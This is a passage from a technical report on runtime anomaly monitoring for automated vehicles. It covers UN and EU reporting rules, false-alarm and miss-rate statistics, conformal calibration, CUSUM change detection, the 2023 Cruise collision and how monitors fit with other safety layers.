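The manufacturer needs a process for monitoring vehicles after release, assessing newly discovered hazards and responding to them, for example with a software update. The standard does not specify a method. Crash reports, customer complaints, recordings of hard braking and anomaly monitors can all help.

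"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, which is different from being unlike the normal data. If nobody has noticed that a planner fails at ordinary junctions, that hazard is in area 3, but a novelty detector will not flag it. Many of the cases it does flag will be harmless and belong in area 4. The detector can therefore reveal only some of the hazards in area 3, and people still have to assess what it flags.

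### UN and EU rules on monitoring

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must also submit a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

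The rules exist in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is binding on the countries that apply it, which should include Japan and the EU's members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, and each country decides how to put it into domestic law.

Regulation No. 185 is still not in force in early December 2026, although UN News expected it to take effect within about a month. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

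The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles and requires manufacturers to report on vehicles in service. An amendment that took effect in March 2026 added requirements for automated valet parking, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*. In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until July 2027.

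A manufacturer could meet these monitoring duties without an anomaly detector, since the main requirements are to track performance and report serious events. Simple measures may be enough for part of this work. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the European Commission presented research in October 2026 on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American driving study. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision reached 0.832. A manufacturer should compare any learned detector it wants to use for this purpose with these measures.

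### False alarms when anomalies are rare

Most of the tests contained far more anomalies than ordinary traffic does, and this greatly affects how many flags are correct. If a share π of cases are anomalies, d is the detection rate and α is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α).

The monitor for tracked objects caught 23.4% of falsified speeds at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table applies these two rates to a hypothetical million tracked objects.

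| Anomalies among the objects | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the test | 117,000 | 383,000 | 5,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 2,340 | 7,660 | 9,900 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 234 | 766 | 9,990 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 | 77 | 9,999 | 0.2% |

Nobody knows the true share, which depends on the vehicle's perception system and on what counts as an anomaly. If it were one in 1,000, a reviewer would look at about 44 flags for each real error they found.

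A city car would encounter a million objects in 250 hours or less, based on the nuScenes recordings, which yielded about 22,000 usable tracks from at most 5.6 hours of driving. That works out at about 40 flags an hour. A fleet of 1,000 such cars driving two hours a day would produce about 80,000 flags a day. At one minute per flag, reviewing them would take more than 160 people working eight-hour days.

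Raising the threshold would reduce the workload. For half of the flags to be correct at one anomaly in 1,000 objects, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.023% with no loss of detections. In practice some detections would be lost. The test was too small to measure how many, because a rate of 0.023% among its 3,841 normal objects is less than one false alarm.

Checking for misses takes even more work, since only about one in 1,300 of the unflagged objects is an anomaly.

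### Guaranteed false-alarm rates

A safety case needs evidence that the false-alarm rate measured in a test will hold on the road. Conformal prediction, a statistical method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, can guarantee this under one assumption. The engineer sets aside n normal cases that played no part in fitting the detector and scores them. A new case with score s then gets the p-value

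p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1),

and the monitor flags it if p ≤ α. If the new case is normal and exchangeable with the calibration cases, the chance of a false alarm is at most α. "Exchangeable" means that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally probable.

With 99 calibration cases and an α of 5%, the monitor flags a new case only if at most four calibration scores are at least as high, which puts the new case among the top five of 100. A normal case is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at most a 5% chance of being flagged.

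The guarantee holds however bad the detector is. A detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would satisfy it, and would catch about 5% of anomalies. The argument for the guarantee doesn't involve anomalies, so it doesn't limit how many the detector misses.

The false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 99 cases, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points, and with 9,999 cases by about 0.2. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration cases is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 cases.

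Video frames fit the assumption poorly because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Suppose an engineer calibrates on ten drives of 1,000 frames each, and all frames within a drive have almost the same score. The 10,000 frames then contain only about as much information as ten independent cases. A threshold exceeded by 1% of these frames will lie within the narrow range of scores from the highest-scoring drive. Although the nominal rate is 1%, a new drive has a one in 11 chance (about 9%) of scoring higher than all ten, in which case the monitor would flag nearly every frame in it.

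One remedy is to calibrate on whole drives, for example by using the highest score from each. The p-value then applies to a drive, and a 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 calibration drives. This overstates the evidence less, but the reviewer learns only that something in the drive was unusual.

Traffic also changes, so calibration data from summer is not exchangeable with driving in winter. A software update can also shift every score. In an extreme example, a threshold that accepted 95% of German images rejected practically all of the Indian street scenes. So many flags may be useful as a warning that conditions have changed, but the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds.

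An engineer could regularly recalibrate the monitor on recent driving to keep its false-alarm rate under control. But if a new fault appears in many vehicles at once, the recent data will contain it, and the monitor will gradually stop flagging it.

### How many caught anomalies are enough

Evidence about misses has to come from anomalies. If a monitor misses a share m of a certain kind of anomaly, the chance that it catches n independent examples in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

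m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent anomalies, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The R-U-MAAD benchmark contains 80 abnormal drives. At 95% confidence, a monitor that caught all 80 could still miss up to 3.7% of such drives, and a monitor that missed one of the 80 could miss up to 5.8%. The drives cover 13 classes of bad driving, or about six drives per class. If a monitor caught all of six examples of ghost driving, its miss rate for ghost driving could still be as high as 39%.

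The calculation holds only if the engineer fixes the threshold before the test, because a low enough threshold will catch all 80 anomalies. The examples must also be independent, so 80 frames of the same billboard count as roughly one example.

The test anomalies should also be a random sample of those the vehicle will encounter, which is the hardest condition to meet. Staged drives include only what their designers thought of, and accident videos on YouTube include only what people chose to upload. The bound applies only to further anomalies of the same kind from the same source. Testing on ghost drivers, however many, gives no bound for trailers carrying trees, and because every detector accepts some anomalies, no bound covers all kinds.

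### Detecting a change over time

Single cases are often ambiguous, while a run of slightly unusual ones can be convincing. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, used this to detect when a vehicle's forecasts of other road users become unreliable. Their method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), is a standard technique from industrial quality control. It keeps a running total

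Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log [g(εₜ) / f(εₜ)]),

where εₜ is the latest prediction error, f is the density of errors in familiar conditions and g is their density after a change. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose errors average 1 metre in familiar conditions and 3 metres after a change, both following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Each reading ε then adds 2(ε − 2) to the total. The change comes at reading 4, and b is 5.

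| Reading | Error (m) | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | +2.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.7 | +1.4 | 5.6 |

The isolated error at reading 2 has no lasting effect, while three large errors in a row set off the alarm. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the warning. Setting b = |log α| keeps the average number of false alarms per reading below α, and for small α the worst-case average delay is roughly

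|log α| / D,

where D measures how different the two densities are (their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 2 in the example). One false alarm per 1,000 readings costs a delay of about 3.5 readings, and one per million costs about 6.9. A thousandfold reduction in false alarms only doubles the delay, which makes the method attractive for a monitor that runs all day.

These formulas assume that readings are independent given the conditions. Forecasts made half a second apart cover almost the same future, so their errors will usually be similar, and the true false-alarm rate may be higher than the formulas give.

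On the ApolloScape dataset of urban traffic, Guo and colleagues compared several methods at the same average time between false alarms. CUSUM needed three readings to detect a change when given both densities in full, and eight when given only their means and variances. Two simpler statistical tests needed 15 and 50.

All of these CUSUM versions use information about errors after the change, which requires examples of anomalies. Another version replaces g with f shifted upwards by an assumed amount κ. It worked in a test in which the true shift was 2.5 and κ was 1, but failed when κ was 5 or 10. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the true shift is η, the average amount added per reading after the change is

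κ(η − κ/2) / σ².

This is positive only if κ is less than twice the true shift. A κ of 5 is exactly at that limit, so the total does not tend to rise. An engineer who doesn't know how large the shift will be should therefore assume a small one.

Trajectory prediction errors are normally higher in a busy city centre than on a motorway, so a single detection threshold is too sensitive in one place or too lenient in the other. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) addresses this with a detector that estimates from each error whether the vehicle is in a low-error or high-error phase, and uses a separate density and threshold for each. This raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.93 with one prediction network and from 0.89 to 0.95 with another.

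The AUPR values in the same tests were 0.11 and 0.20, which again shows how low precision can be when anomalies are rare. The average delay was 8.2 steps with full knowledge of the errors after a change and 12.4 steps with none, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.035. By the paper's definition, that rate means one false alarm every 29 steps. In a separate simulation, the average gap between false alarms was more than 2,000 steps. Guo and Su do not explain this difference, which matters a great deal for whether the monitor is usable.

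Both studies created their anomalies by altering recorded tracks to make the forecasts worse. In the earlier study, the alterations raised one network's average error on ApolloScape from 1.68 to 4.15 metres. A monitor that tracks forecast errors is bound to respond to such changes, so the tests are better evidence of how quickly it detects a change than of which real events it would detect. Still, unlike most novelty scores, its score measures a failure of the vehicle's own software.

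The vehicle also can't compute a forecast's error until it has seen what the other road user did. With the nuScenes settings, each forecast covers six seconds, so the full error is available six seconds after the forecast, in addition to the reported delay. That is far too slow for detecting a swerving car, but acceptable for lasting problems such as snow or a misaligned sensor.

### The Cruise collision

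Even a timely alarm does not ensure the right response. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked but struck her, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over.

The car detected the collision. According to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA the following month, the software wrongly classified it as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera still had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

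The car had already detected that the event was abnormal but had not correctly identified what had happened, so a detector that only flagged the abnormality would not have helped. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the car.

It is difficult to justify a single safe response to all anomalies. *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* (Mosin, Staron and colleagues, 2022) describes a "safety cage" that detects situations outside a network's intended range and switches to predefined safe instructions. A safety case for this design would need evidence that those instructions are safe in the situations that trigger them, which is difficult to test when the hazards are unknown.

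In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when a network predicts the consequences of a vehicle's or robot's actions, accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety. They argue that developers also have to trace how an error passes through planning and control to the final action. For a monitor, that means testing the whole sequence from the first sensor reading until the vehicle stops.

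The collision also shows a weakness of monitoring after release, because regulators can act only on the information they receive. The car had recorded what happened, but Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that it had dragged the pedestrian, and the company agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### Where a monitor is useful

The strongest argument for using a monitor is that it can help find hazards nobody had thought of. In the example with one anomaly per 1,000 objects, only 2.3% of flags are correct, but a reviewer who picked objects at random would find an anomaly only 0.1% of the time. An engineer with limited hours would therefore find about 23 times as many anomalies by reviewing flagged objects as by reviewing the same number at random.

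This benefit exists only for anomalies that matter. Even a large number of correct flags is useless in practice if nearly all of them show the same harmless tracking glitch. A manufacturer could measure the benefit by recording how many flags lead to a new entry in its list of known hazards, and how long each correction takes.

The same records can give a rough idea of how much remains to be found. Under the Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about

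number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases seen.

If reviewers have sorted 500 confirmed anomalies into kinds, and 20 kinds have appeared only once, there is about a 4% chance that the next confirmed anomaly will be of a new kind. If this estimate falls over time, it would be useful evidence for a safety case. But it covers only anomalies that the monitor can detect, and is valid only if traffic and software stay the same.

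Anomaly detectors can also help choose data to label or test on. Mosin and colleagues suggest using them to select test images that are likely to reveal errors, since randomly chosen images mostly show routine driving. They used autoencoders to detect vehicles in simulated highway images. The best reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.993 on two datasets, but performance varied considerably between experiments, which supports some caution about the choice of detector.

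Engineers who label only flagged data will not find the cases the monitor misses. Labelling a random sample of unflagged cases as well is inexpensive and lets them estimate the error rate in ordinary traffic, which they cannot do from flagged cases alone.

A flag is also only the start of an investigation. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider systems in which one network handles the entire driving task, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident involving such a system. An unusual embedding from the network would show investigators where to look in the recordings, but they might still not know what to fix.

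A monitor in the vehicle can be one layer among several, alongside plausibility checks, collision checks on the planned path and redundant sensors. It adds less protection the more its misses overlap with those of the other layers. Suppose a collision check and a monitor each miss 20% of dangerous situations. If their misses are independent, both fail in 4% of these situations. If the monitor misses half of the situations that the collision check misses, both fail in 10%.

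Layers are likely to overlap when they share an input, as AESOP's two checks do. The most useful test would therefore run all the layers on the same dangerous situations and count how many only the monitor catches. It should also count unnecessary interventions, since the adapted version of AESOP made a simulated car drive worse than it did without a monitor.
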